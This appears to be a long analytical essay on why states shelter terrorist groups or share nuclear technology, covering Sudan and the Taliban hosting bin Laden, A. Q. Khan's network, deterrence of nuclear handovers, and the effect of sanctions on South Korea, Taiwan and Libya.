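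General measures of state weakness are a poor guide to where havens form. In the weakest states, rival militias can threaten a foreign group, its members stand out, and it may struggle to find banks or reliable transport. Pakistan and Kenya offer more of what such groups need than Somalia does. France is not a weak state, yet it was a haven for Basque separatists for years. Havens depend on whether a government can deal with a particular group in a particular place.

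### Sudan makes bin Laden leave

Sudan's Islamists took power as part of a coalition in 1989, and their leader, Hassan al-Turabi, invited bin Laden to move his organization there. Bin Laden arrived in 1991. According to the 9/11 Commission's *The Foundation of the New Terrorism* (2004), he agreed to build roads and help the government in its war against southern separatists. In return, Turabi would let him use Sudan as a base for his businesses and for preparing jihad. Bin Laden's construction company built a highway from Khartoum to the Red Sea.

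Egypt, Syria, Jordan and Libya soon objected to Sudan sheltering their enemies, and the United States named Sudan a state sponsor of terrorism in 1993. In June 1995 gunmen who had sheltered in Sudan and received help from bin Laden tried to kill Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in Ethiopia. When Sudan refused to hand over three suspects, the UN Security Council criticized it. American diplomats left Khartoum in February 1996, and in April the Council imposed sanctions, which mainly restricted Sudanese diplomats and officials.

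The government facing these pressures was divided. President Omar al-Bashir, a general, had never been completely under Turabi's control, and as the pressure grew, his supporters began to displace Turabi's. The government told bin Laden that it would give in to Libya's demands, so he had to send his Libyan followers away. Sudan's currency was also falling, and some of bin Laden's companies were running out of money.

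Sudanese officials offered to send bin Laden to Saudi Arabia if the Saudis pardoned him, but the Saudis didn't want him back. The Sudanese also asked Washington what would ease the pressure on Sudan. The 9/11 Commission's staff report *Diplomacy* says that American officials replied with eight demands, and that the one about bin Laden was only for information on his contacts in Sudan. Former Sudanese officials have said that they offered to hand him to the United States, but the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults* finds no credible evidence of this and notes that no American court had yet indicted him.

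Bin Laden flew to Afghanistan on 19 May 1996. A senior al-Qaeda prisoner later said that Sudan's government had seized everything bin Laden owned in Sudan. If so, the government may have profited from evicting him as well as from letting him in.

Sudan is good evidence that divisions matter, because the pressure gave Bashir's side a reason to get rid of a guest whom Turabi had invited. It is weaker evidence that the divisions decided the outcome, since a united government facing hostile neighbours, UN sanctions and a guest who was running out of money might have done the same.

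Sudan got little immediate credit for expelling bin Laden. Asharq Al-Awsat's *New Secrets Revealed about Bin Laden's Years in Sudan* quotes his parting prediction that his departure wouldn't solve the country's problems with the Americans. Washington imposed economic sanctions the next year, though the Bush administration later called Sudan a "strong partner" against terrorism, according to the Brookings Institution. Al-Qaeda lost money and members in the move, but its new host was much harder to influence. Expelling a group can make it more dangerous if its next host is less cautious.

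### Why the Taliban kept him

The Taliban, the Islamist movement that was conquering Afghanistan, didn't invite bin Laden. He landed in Jalalabad a few months before they captured it. Their leader, Mullah Omar, got him to promise to keep quiet, but bin Laden broke that promise with a television interview in March 1997. Omar then moved him to Kandahar, probably to watch him more closely.

In the summer of 1998 the head of Saudi intelligence, Prince Turki, used threats and possibly bribes to get the Taliban to promise to give up bin Laden. In August al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa, and the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan. When Turki returned in September, Omar went back on the promise and denounced the Saudi government, which then cut off official aid to the Taliban.

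In October 1999 the Security Council demanded that the Taliban hand over bin Laden and imposed economic and travel sanctions. At the end of that year the Taliban's ministers voted unanimously to stand by him. The Council added an arms embargo in December 2000. The 9/11 Commission's staff saw no effect from either set of sanctions on the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar.

One explanation is ideology, which tends to make sponsors harder to pressure. In *Afghanistan under the Taliban*, Byman (2012) calls the regime a "highly energetic and enthusiastic" sponsor. Omar refused to meet non-Muslims and cared little about foreign trade, so threats to isolate him had little effect. But ideology can't easily explain why he promised Turki to hand over bin Laden, unless he never meant it.

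The Taliban also had strong reasons to keep bin Laden. Byman reports that he channelled tens of millions of dollars a year to them, twice their official budget. Al-Qaeda trained fighters for their civil war against the Northern Alliance, and Brigade 055, an Arab unit loyal to bin Laden, was among the most important units on their side. These reasons fit the original decision rule even if the host was neither weak nor divided.

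There is evidence that the Taliban were divided over hosting bin Laden. Common Dreams (2011) reports on research by Alex Strick van Linschoten and Felix Kuehn into the Taliban's relations with al-Qaeda. In a message on a former al-Qaeda laptop, Arab jihadists in Afghanistan described a "crisis" between Omar and bin Laden and feared that the Taliban might expel them. A faction under Mullah Mohammed Rabbani pushed hard for bin Laden's removal, but lost influence when Rabbani died in April 2001. American intelligence also picked up arguments among the Taliban about whether bin Laden should stay.

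The movement disagreed about its guest, but Omar kept control and executed some subordinates who opposed his support for bin Laden. He valued bin Laden as an "important connector" to the wider Muslim world.

The last explanation is that hosts don't believe in the threat. In April 1998 Taliban officials told an American delegation that bin Laden was no danger to the United States. After the embassy bombings, American officials warned that they would hold the Taliban responsible for any further attack and might respond with a military assault, but only sanctions followed for the next three years. Policy Options describes a meeting just after the attacks of 11 September at which the Taliban's foreign minister, Wakil Ahmed Muttawakil, still wanted proof of bin Laden's involvement. He refused to hand bin Laden to the United States but offered to try him in Afghanistan. Asking for proof is also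 a common way to stall, so this doesn't establish what the Taliban believed.

Pakistan gave the Taliban more reason to doubt threats of punishment. It kept sending them military aid through both rounds of sanctions and never threatened to stop. As outsiders, the Taliban also had little stake in world trade, and Pakistan softened the penalties they did face. These conditions, together with bin Laden's money and fighters, probably explain their refusal to give him up better than internal division does. The Taliban are a poor example of a host that couldn't comply, since there is little evidence that Omar ever tried.

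### Does a haven make a group safer?

In *A Blessing or a Curse?* (2012), the political scientist David Carter examined whether state sponsors help terrorist groups survive. He found that groups with a haven from a sponsor were more likely to be destroyed by force. He studied groups active since the late 1960s, distinguishing those whose sponsor gave them a haven from those with other kinds of support or none. He estimated the risk that a group's enemies would destroy it by force separately from the risk that it would end in another way, such as by falling apart.

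Carter's explanation is that host governments betray the groups they shelter. A government that shelters a group risks an attack on its own soil. It can reduce that risk by secretly telling the group's enemy where to find its members, which it is well placed to know. A sponsor that only sends money faces less risk of attack and knows less about where the members are.

Carter's finding seems to contradict Arsenault and Bacon, who argue that the most dangerous and longest-lasting groups all had havens. They count at least 39 groups with havens among the 58 that the United States listed as foreign terrorist organizations. But a list of existing groups leaves out those that had havens and didn't survive, so it can't show whether havens improve a group's chances. Carter's comparison is better suited to that question. Arsenault and Bacon also count havens that no government offered, where there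 may be no host who knows enough to betray the group.

The data cover sponsorship and how groups ended, so they can't establish that hosts inform on their guests, and tips between intelligence services usually stay secret. The same result could have other causes. A haven gathers a group's members in one place, where an enemy can find and bomb them without the host's help. Governments may also work harder to destroy groups that a foreign state supports. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how the attackers found their targets and whether hosts became more helpful after someone threatened them.

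Some cases do fit. In 1994 Sudan let French agents take Carlos the Jackal, a Venezuelan terrorist, from Khartoum. After the attacks of September 2001, hundreds of Pakistani officials helped the United States make important arrests, including that of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who had planned the attacks. Pakistan had reason to fear American anger, but it also received relief from many of the sanctions over its nuclear programme and a pledge of $3 billion in aid. Fear of attack may have been only part of its motive.

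Qatar fits Carter's argument less well, because some officials in a divided host may warn a guest even if others inform on him. In January 1996 the United States asked Qatar's ruler for help in capturing Mohammed, who reportedly worked for a government agency there. Qatari officials first said they had him under surveillance, then asked for a plan that would hide their role, and finally reported that he had disappeared. The 9/11 Commission's staff couldn't establish whether anybody had warned him, and he may have left for other reasons. But American officials had delayed the request because they feared a leak.

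### How much did Pakistan know about Khan's sales?

In 2008 A. Q. Khan withdrew his confession that he had acted alone, telling reporters that the army had supervised a flight carrying centrifuges to North Korea in 2000, when Musharraf was in power. Neither statement is reliable on its own, since Khan confessed shortly before his pardon and withdrew the confession while he was trying to end his house arrest.

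The other evidence differs by customer. In Iran's case, suspicion has fallen on General Mirza Aslam Beg, Pakistan's army chief from 1988 to 1991. Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, recalled Beg warning him in 1990 that Pakistan might share nuclear technology with Iran if the United States cut off aid. Beg denied approving any transfer. Khan's associates had made their first deal with Iran in 1987, before Beg became army chief.

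The case that Pakistani officials knew about Khan's dealings is strongest for North Korea. The Pakistani state needed the missiles that North Korea was selling, and the army guarded Khan's laboratory. In his 2006 memoir, Musharraf described a report from about 1999 that North Korean nuclear experts posing as missile engineers were getting secret briefings on centrifuges at the laboratory. Khan denied it when questioned, and stayed in charge of the laboratory until 2001. He later released a letter, apparently from a North Korean official, about payments to senior Pakistani officers. The officers called it a forgery.

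There is much less evidence of official involvement in the Libyan deal. Many of the parts never passed through Pakistan, so Pakistani officials could have missed most of the deal.

The army leadership probably knew at least the outline of the North Korean trade, and some officers may have known about Iran. The leadership seems less likely to have planned the sales to Libya. This fits Arsenault and Bacon's advice to judge a government's will separately for each actor it hosts, since the army could have approved one of Khan's deals, ignored another and known nothing of a third.

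That makes it hard for foreign governments to decide whom to hold responsible. Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, faced this problem after a truck bomb killed 19 Americans in Saudi Arabia in 1996. Evidence pointed to Iranian officials, but she told the 9/11 Commission that the involvement of some officials wouldn't prove that the Iranian government as a whole was responsible. A divided host may therefore escape a penalty that a united one would face, which gives a government some reason not to look closely at what its generals are doing.

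### Threats to a host that cannot comply

The original decision rule covers letting a guest in. Evicting one also depends on whether the attempt works. Suppose foreign governments already know about the guest and will lift their penalty only if it goes. The host should try to evict it if

q(C − L) > E

where q is the chance of success, C the penalty it would escape, L what it would lose with the guest gone, and E the cost of trying, including any revenge by the guest.

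Suppose C = 20, L = 4 and E = 6. A strong host with q = 0.9 tries, because q(C − L) is 14.4, which is more than E. A weak host with q = 0.2 does nothing, because q(C − L) is only 3.2. To make the weak host try, its enemies would have to raise the penalty above 34, and the attempt would still fail four times out of five. If q were zero, no threat would work. Training and equipment that raised the weak host's q from 0.2 to 0.4 would make it try without a higher penalty and would double its chance of success.

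The view's most useful implication applies to contested havens. If a host is able but unwilling to act, more equipment won't help, but a threat may work if it reaches the people who control the group it shelters. A penalty on the whole country may not affect them. Strikes can even help the wrong faction. Arsenault and Bacon think the American missile strikes of 1998 made bin Laden more admired and did nothing to make the Taliban question giving him a haven.

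Foreign governments could instead waive the penalty for any host that makes an honest attempt. With the same numbers, the weak host would then gain 20 by trying and expect to lose only 6.8, so it would try. But a host can fake an attempt. Byman quotes a senior American intelligence official who predicted in 2004 that Musharraf would send troops into the tribal areas to placate Washington, but that they would consistently be "just a bit tardy" when they had a chance to catch important targets.

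A government that likes a terrorist group it hosts also has little reason to build a police force that could remove it. Arsenault and Bacon would therefore tie aid to steps that even a weak government can take, such as passing laws and prosecuting the group's members. A government that won't take those steps is probably unwilling to act against the group, even if it says its army is too weak.

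## The view that fear of retaliation rules out the worst deals

Pakistan has supported armed groups for decades and has had nuclear weapons since about 1990, yet nobody has found evidence that it ever gave a nuclear weapon to any of those groups. Nobody has found evidence that any other nuclear-armed state gave one to an armed group either.

One explanation is that a government that would not survive the retaliation will refuse such a deal whatever the guest offers. The penalty on exposure, C in the decision rule, is then so large that even a small chance of it is enough to deter the host. If a deal is worth 100 to the host before any penalty, and the penalty is 10,000, the host should refuse if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 1%.

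### Could a state arm terrorists and stay anonymous?

*Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) examines the fear that a hostile state might attack the United States by secretly passing a nuclear weapon to terrorists. That fear was a central argument for invading Iraq in 2003.

On this view, a leader who didn't care about retaliation could use the weapon directly, with missiles or, as Lieber and Press suggest in *The Sham of All Fears*, with special forces if the target were out of range. A leader who does care about retaliation gains from using terrorists only if nobody traces the weapon back to the state that supplied it.

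To estimate the chance of that, they looked at conventional terrorism, using the Global Terrorism Database, which a research consortium called START maintains. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013) gives the sample as more than 18,000 attacks worldwide between 1998 and 2008. An attack counted as attributed if the database's researchers had identified the attacker. According to Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, 40–45% of all attacks were attributed, depending on the coding. The rate was much higher for the deadliest attacks.

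| Attacks | Share attributed |
|---|---|
| Worldwide, 0–4 deaths | 40% |
| Worldwide, more than 100 deaths | 73% |
| In the United States or a major ally, 10 or more deaths | 97% |

The last figure is based on 36 of 37 attacks. If those 37 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be from about 86% to nearly 100%. Even 86% is far above the 1% in the example.

These rates apply only to the group that carried out the attack. Lieber and Press argue that its sponsor could also be identified because there would be few suspects. They think a government would trust a nuclear weapon only to a capable group that it had worked with for years and that could keep the secret indefinitely. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, says Pakistan would hardly trust Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, and Iran would hardly trust Lashkar-e-Taiba. Established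 groups with state support typically have one sponsor, so identifying the group would nearly identify the state. Of the six states that sponsored terrorism, only Pakistan had nuclear weapons or enough material to make one.

That list of suspects has grown since 2013. The United States again designated North Korea a state sponsor of terrorism in 2017, and Iran later enriched uranium to near weapons grade. The list still has only three suspects, but investigators of an AI attack might face many more.

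Lieber and Press conclude that a leader should expect the same punishment for giving terrorists a nuclear weapon as for using one directly. They therefore reject the fear of a handover as a reason to attack Iran's nuclear programme. They also want American officials to stop playing down their ability to trace an attack, because that might encourage someone to attempt one.

### Is conventional terrorism a good guide?

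A nuclear explosion would destroy much of the evidence at the scene. Scientists can sometimes trace nuclear material by its physical signature, but they need samples from other countries for comparison, and the American collection has gaps. Press argues that this debate pays too much attention to physical evidence. Investigators have usually identified terrorists through intercepted messages, informants and diplomatic contacts. They had firmly linked al-Qaeda to the attacks of September 2001 well before it claimed responsibility.

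Other governments would also have strong reasons to help. Iran and Pakistan both gave the United States intelligence after those attacks, partly to clear themselves. If Carter is right that hosts inform on the groups they shelter, some of that help could come from governments close to the attackers. Leah adds that terrorists can get conventional weapons from many places but nuclear material from very few.

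None of this accounts for differences in the attackers' motives. Many terrorist groups want publicity, so some of the groups in the data probably made little effort to hide. A group protecting a nuclear sponsor would be much more careful. The 97% rate is therefore probably too high for a nuclear attack, but the true rate would have to be far lower to make the gamble attractive.

### Would the punishment follow?

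A victim might identify the sponsor and still hesitate to retaliate. *Uncertain Justice for Nuclear Terror* (2007) considers a policy of retaliating against any state whose material terrorists used, judges its prospects for deterrence uncertain, and recommends leaving the American response ambiguous. The Bush and Obama administrations both did so, threatening to hold states that helped terrorists get nuclear weapons "fully accountable" without committing to a particular response (Litwak, *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*, 2016).

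Lieber and Press doubt that uncertainty would restrain a victim. If Hezbollah set off a nuclear bomb in Israel, they ask, would Israel's leaders spare Iran because they weren't quite certain where the bomb came from? The example is persuasive, but Israel and Iran were already enemies. The United States might be more hesitant to retaliate against Pakistan, because it has often needed Pakistan's help and Pakistan could threaten nuclear retaliation against American forces or allies within reach.

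A divided government might also have an excuse. A reader of their summary suggested that Pakistan or Iran could blame a small part of its security forces, and noted how little the United States had punished Pakistan after finding bin Laden there. Press replied by predicting that an adviser would be hanged for asking Iran's supreme leader to approve an attack and then tell the Americans that a rogue commander had stolen the bombs.

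That is a good answer for a government that plans the excuse in advance, but it doesn't cover a commander who really does act alone. Press accepts that such a person could get a bomb if Iran's government collapsed, but treats this as a separate danger from a deliberate transfer.

### Theft needs no decision by the state

In *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013), the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation agrees that a deliberate handover is very unlikely, but considers it more likely that terrorists would steal material and build a crude bomb themselves. The world then had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium, so losing enough for one bomb would hardly show up in the accounts. An insider could also help terrorists without the government's approval. In August 2001, two Pakistani nuclear scientists met bin Laden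 in Afghanistan.

The thieves may not fear retaliation either. The National Academies warn that some groups, including ISIS, try to provoke it, hoping to start a wider war or fulfill apocalyptic beliefs.

Fear of punishment might still make a government guard its weapons better. Litwak would keep the threat against negligent states deliberately vague for this reason, but points out that the threat can also make them less willing to accept help with security. The United States spent about $100 million helping Pakistan protect its arsenal, yet Pakistan never let American experts visit its nuclear sites. Pakistan also moves warheads by road, partly because some of its officials fear the United States might seize them. Warheads on the road are easier for terrorists to steal, so fear of American action may have made theft more likely.

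### A government that expects to fall anyway

Iran's record is a closer test of deterrence than the absence of nuclear handovers, because Iran has long armed Hezbollah and could have supplied worse weapons. Litwak reports that Iran has not given its proxies chemical or biological weapons. Fear of American or Israeli retaliation is a likely reason. Byman, whom Litwak quotes, adds that using such weapons could discredit both Hezbollah and Iran.

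Byman expects this restraint to fail in one situation, an invasion meant to overthrow Iran's government. A penalty deters only if a government can avoid it by refusing the deal. Leaders who expect to lose power, and perhaps their lives, whatever they do have little more to fear from arming terrorists. An invasion meant to stop a government from arming terrorists could therefore lead it to do so.

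Litwak's advice on North Korea has the same problem. He wants the United States to state openly that it could overthrow the regime by non-nuclear means if North Korea transfers nuclear capabilities to terrorists. The threat can work only if North Korea's leaders also believe they will be left in power if they don't transfer them.

### The reactor in Syria

North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. President George W. Bush responded by warning that the United States would hold it "fully accountable" for transferring nuclear weapons or material to other states or non-state groups. North Korea was already helping Syria build a reactor suited to producing plutonium for weapons. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007, before it began operating.

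Litwak dates the transfer to 2007, which would make it a direct challenge to Bush's warning. But American intelligence officials said in 2008 that construction had begun in 2001, so much of the help must have come before the warning. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens to a seller after its customer is caught than of whether the warning deterred the seller.

North Korea itself faced almost no consequences. Nobody attacked it, and the UN had sanctioned it for its own nuclear test. In February 2007, it had agreed with the United States and four other countries to dismantle its nuclear complex at Yongbyon and disclose its nuclear activities. Its eventual disclosure left out its nuclear exports. The Bush administration nevertheless took North Korea off the list of state sponsors of terrorism in October 2008, thirteen months after the Israeli raid.

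The administration presumably didn't want to lose the agreement on Yongbyon. It also had no attractive military option. In 1994 the Clinton administration had decided against bombing Yongbyon for fear of starting a general war in Korea, and by 2007 North Korea had tested a bomb. Washington was reluctant to attack even Syria, because its mistaken claims about Iraq's weapons had damaged its credibility and it feared that Syria would cause more trouble for American forces in Iraq.

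Pakistan also went unpunished for Khan's exports. Litwak finds that the Bush administration evidently chose not to impose sanctions because it wanted Pakistan's help against al-Qaeda and information about Khan's network. Israel destroyed Iraq's French-built reactor in 1981 but did not attack France.

These cases count against any broad claim that fear of retaliation keeps states out of the nuclear trade. They don't contradict Lieber and Press's narrower argument, which is about attacks by terrorists. A government that threatens to hold a seller "fully accountable" and then does very little may also make such threats less believable.

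### When states help others to build a bomb

In *Exporting the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) studied why states give what he calls sensitive nuclear assistance. This means helping another country design or build a weapon, supplying a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helping build a plant that can produce such material by enriching uranium or extracting plutonium from used fuel. The term excludes missiles, uranium mining, and ordinary research and power reactors.

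Kroenig argues that once a country has a nuclear bomb, stronger states can no longer safely invade it or convincingly threaten it. A state that was already too weak to invade it loses little, and may gain if the bomb restrains a rival. From this, Kroenig (2010), in a talk also titled *Exporting the Bomb*, predicts that states are more likely to help another country get the bomb when they are weak relative to that country, when they share an enemy with it, and when they don't depend on a superpower for their security.

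France's help to Israel fits well. Both countries opposed Egypt, which was supporting the rebels fighting French rule in Algeria. From 1959 France built Israel a plutonium-producing reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium. It also gave Israel a weapon design and let Israelis observe French nuclear tests. A superpower can stop such a sale. Argentina considered providing Libya with plutonium extraction facilities in 1985 but backed out under American pressure, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of the book *Exporting the Bomb*.

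Statistical results from data for 1951 to 2000 support all three predictions. Good Authority's *Why Do States Share Nuclear Secrets?* (2008) notes that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty were also less likely to give sensitive help. The results did not support economic motives as an explanation.

The data are thin, however. A companion article, Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009), lists only 14 supplier-recipient pairs, involving six suppliers and 12 recipients. France accounts for five pairs, and China and Pakistan for three each. Pakistan's three count only if Khan's exports were state policy. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Parsing the Hype* (2010), David Albright accepts that this was true of the exports to North Korea, but not of those to Libya or most of those to Iran.

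Superpower pressure is also hard to measure because a superpower may have more urgent concerns. Washington did in its dealings with Pakistan during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, according to a review in Pacific Affairs.

North Korea helped Syria after the period the data cover, but the case meets Kroenig's conditions. North Korea could not have invaded Syria, both were hostile to the United States, and North Korea had lost its Soviet protector. This complicates the view that protectors encourage hosting by shielding hosts from punishment, because losing its protector may have removed a restraint on North Korea.

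North Korea's motive is less clear. The Strategic Studies Quarterly review describes it as mainly financial, and Robert Gates, the former US defence secretary, said North Korea would sell anything to anyone with cash. Strategy and money may both have mattered. The need for cash explains why a state looks for customers, and Kroenig's conditions might describe which ones it considers safe to supply.

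In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig estimates that receiving sensitive nuclear help raised a state's risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by more than 700%. Montgomery, by contrast, argues that foreign help can slow a programme. Kroenig's estimate rests on few cases, since only nine states acquired the bomb in the period he studied, and only three of them, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. Suppliers may also have chosen customers who were likely to succeed anyway. Kroenig tried to correct for this by comparing recipients with similar states that got no help, and the estimated effect became larger. However, he could match states only on traits he had measured.

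### Selling a weapon and selling the means to make one

Governments have sold or given away the means to make nuclear weapons several times, but none is known to have handed over a finished weapon. Supplying a finished weapon is riskier because it could destroy a city within days of the handover, and the victim would immediately start looking for the supplier. An enrichment plant or reactor takes years to produce a bomb. Israel is thought to have built its first weapon in 1967, eight years after French help began. The recipient of a plant is also usually a state, which could lose its own territory and government if it used the bomb.

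That last point makes the record harder to interpret, because the known transfers differ from the feared one in two ways.

| What the government transfers | To another state | To a terrorist group |
|---|---|---|
| A finished weapon, with control over it | No known case | No known case |
| The means to make one | Up to 14 supplier–recipient pairs by 2000, and North Korea's help to Syria | No known case |

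Fear of a traceable terrorist attack is probably not the whole explanation, because no government is known to have given finished weapons even to friendly states, where that fear should be weaker. Governments may value the weapons too highly or be unwilling to give up control of them. A group that received a bomb could choose a different target from the one its sponsor wanted, or reveal who supplied it. These dangers to the host belong partly to K in the decision rule, and they would remain even if the host were sure that nobody could trace the weapon. Leah also asks why a state would give a group so much power when it could supply conventional arms and keep more control.

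The line between a weapon and the means to make one isn't always clear. In the 1980s China reportedly gave Pakistan about 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium and a bomb design. Pakistan still had to assemble the bomb, but the uranium and the design got it past the steps that usually stop a country.

The absence of handovers to terrorists is weaker evidence for deterrence than it seems. Pakistan since 1990 and North Korea since 2006 have together spent about 56 years as nuclear-armed states accused of sponsoring terrorism. If each had a 1% chance of handing over a weapon in any year, there would be a 57% chance of no handover in that time, yet a 1% annual risk of such a disaster would be alarming. Evidence from the Cold War adds a little support for deterrence. American intelligence agencies worried in the 1950s and 1960s that the Soviet Union or China might smuggle a bomb into the United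 States, but Litwak finds no sign in the available records that either government seriously considered it.

The case that states won't give terrorists a finished weapon therefore depends more on Lieber and Press's reasoning about motives than on the record. But Pakistan's approved trade with North Korea and North Korea's help to Syria are enough to show that states will sell the means to make one. They also show that a seller can escape serious punishment after exposure, at least when it has nuclear weapons and Washington wants something else from it.

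## Do penalties or offers of admission change a host's mind?

North Korea faced almost no penalty for helping Syria build a reactor, and the five views suggest different ways to change the next such government's behavior. If exclusion creates hosts, the regime should admit them so that they have something to lose. If hosting is a business, foreign governments could outbid the guest or penalize the host until hosting is no longer profitable. If a protector keeps the host safe, they should deal with the protector first. A weak host may need police and courts before any threat can work. If fear of retaliation matters most, an offer might do harm by making the threat look less serious.

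Penalties are probably more effective than the record of imposed sanctions suggests. Most of the American sanctions that Early studied failed, but a count like Early's includes only sanctions that a government imposed. A state that expects sanctions to hurt badly will usually give in while they are still a threat, or never do the forbidden thing at all, so it won't appear in the count.

Suppose 20 governments would like a nuclear weapon and know that Washington will punish any that tries to get one. Fifteen decide against it because of the threat. The other five go ahead, Washington imposes sanctions on them, and one stops. Anyone who studies only the sanctions will find that they worked in one case out of five, although the policy stopped 16 of the 20 governments. Researchers call this a selection effect, because the threat deters the states that are easier to stop and leaves mostly stubborn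 ones to be sanctioned.

### Miller's test of the hidden successes

Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that American policy on nuclear weapons has worked this way. From 1976, Congress passed laws cutting off aid to countries that traded in the technology for making bomb material outside international safeguards. Before then, a government starting a weapons programme had little reason to expect regular American sanctions. According to a Brown University profile of Miller, nearly a dozen countries started programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since.

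Countries that depend on the United States for their economy or security have more to lose from American sanctions. If Miller is right, they should have become less likely than others to start a programme once the threat of sanctions was credible. Miller tested this prediction on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, compiled a separate list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes in detail. The statistics supported the prediction. The sanctions Washington imposed after the late 1970s failed to halt programmes already under way, because only inward-looking governments with little to lose from a break with the United States were still starting them.

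American protection alone probably doesn't explain why dependent countries held back, since France built a bomb while it was a NATO ally, before Washington had made its threats credible. The timing makes another explanation harder to rule out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, the main suppliers began to coordinate in 1975, and Gheorghe credits their cartel with much of the same decline. Miller's evidence on dependence helps to separate the cartel's effect from that of American threats, because a cartel should hinder buyers whether or not they rely on Washington. Julia MacDonald, who reviewed Miller's later book for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, found the case for the effect of American sanctions from the mid-1970s convincing.

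Lawful nuclear trade may make the threat stronger. In a later article, *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) finds that states with nuclear energy programmes are no more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. These programmes attract monitoring that can detect weapons work, which raises p in the decision rule, and they make a country more vulnerable to sanctions, which raises C. This is some of the best evidence for admitting states to a regime, although suppliers prefer to sell reactors to governments they already trust, which could explain part of the finding.

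Miller's results suggest that states already outside the regime are hard to influence. Threats work on countries with ties to the United States, and sanctions cut those ties. Once Washington has imposed every sanction it can, it has little left to threaten except force, and much of what it can offer is relief from those sanctions.

### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan both began weapons programmes before the American threat was credible, and both gave way when it became specific.

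President Park Chung-hee started secret nuclear weapons work in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops from South Korea. His government arranged to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials warned that the purchase would endanger American financing for South Korea's next power reactor and could damage the whole relationship, including the alliance that protected the country from North Korea. They also suggested that the United States might give more help with civil nuclear power. South Korea ratified the NPT that April and gave up the French plant in early 1976.

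Taiwan began its nuclear weapons program after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a Canadian research reactor well suited to making plutonium and started work on extracting it. In September 1976, under American pressure, Premier Chiang Ching-kuo promised to stop. Taiwan quietly resumed the work in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior official at Taiwan's nuclear research institute and a CIA informant, fled to the United States, and Washington made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

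Taiwan was an outsider by most measures. It had lost its UN seat to Beijing in 1971, and most governments had stopped recognizing it. But its arms and much of its reactor fuel came from the United States, so the penalty it faced (C) was very high. The size of the penalty seems to depend much more on a state's ties to whoever makes the threat than on its international standing.

Both governments also had reason to think that giving up the bomb would keep them under American protection. When that protection looked doubtful in 1977, after President Carter announced plans to withdraw American ground troops, South Korean officials hinted that they might reconsider nuclear weapons. Carter eventually shelved most of the withdrawal. Taiwan's relapse, which a spy reported, suggests that a promise made under pressure needs monitoring for years afterwards.

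### Libya's settlement

Libya had no alliance with Washington to lose. Its settlement took more than a decade, and it began with terrorism.

In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over the Scottish town of Lockerbie, killing 270 people. American and Scottish prosecutors charged two Libyans in 1991, and Libya refused to hand them over. The UN Security Council banned flights to Libya and arms sales in 1992, then froze some of its assets and restricted sales of oil equipment in 1993. In 1998, Britain and the United States agreed to a trial before Scottish judges in the Netherlands. Qadhafi surrendered the two men in April 1999, and the Council immediately suspended its sanctions.

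Libya and the Clinton administration then held secret talks. Martin Indyk, a US participant, later wrote that Libya offered in May 1999 to give up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. Washington set the offer aside and concentrated on compensation for the Lockerbie families. Libya kept buying from Khan's network and received bomb drawings more than two years after the offer.

In March 2003, as American and British forces were about to invade Iraq, Libyan officials approached British intelligence and proposed talks about weapons. That August, Libya accepted responsibility for the actions of its officials in the Lockerbie case and agreed to pay up to $10 million for each victim, about $2.7 billion in all. It would pay 40% when the UN lifted its sanctions for good, 40% when the United States lifted its own, and the rest when the United States took Libya off its list of state sponsors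 of terrorism. The BBC China was seized in October. American and British experts then visited Libyan weapons sites, and on 19 December Libya announced it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles.

Libya handed over its equipment quickly, and an American aircraft took the most sensitive documents and centrifuge parts to Tennessee in January 2004. The United States lifted its travel ban in February and most trade sanctions in April. American companies won 11 of the 15 oil exploration licences that Libya awarded in early 2005. In 2006 the United States restored full diplomatic relations and removed Libya from the terrorism list. Libyan officials still complained that the rewards were slow and small. In late 2009 they delayed the shipment of their last highly enriched uranium out of the country for about a month.

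Participants have disagreed about why Qadhafi did it. Dick Cheney, then the American vice president, credited the Iraq war and pointed out that Libya's announcement came within days of Saddam Hussein's capture. Qadhafi reportedly told Silvio Berlusconi, Italy's prime minister, that events in Iraq had frightened him. Indyk replied that Libya had made the same offer four years before the war, when sanctions were its main problem. Others emphasize the ship, because after its seizure Libya could no longer hide what it had bought.

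The order of events rules out the simplest versions of all three accounts. Libya approached the British seven months before the ship was seized, so the seizure cannot have started the talks, though it may well have made Libya open its sites sooner. The 1999 offer came before the war, but Libya's purchases continued after the offer, so sanctions alone hadn't persuaded Qadhafi to stop. The war could explain why he became more serious in 2003, but not why he thought a deal was available. The Lockerbie settlement seems important there, because he had seen the Security Council suspend sanctions as soon as he did what it asked. American and British officials also told the Libyans that they wanted a change of policy and were not seeking to replace the government.

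Libya was also giving up relatively little, because its programme was still far from producing a bomb and was more useful as something to trade than as a way to get a weapon.

### The overthrow of Qadhafi and the commitment problem

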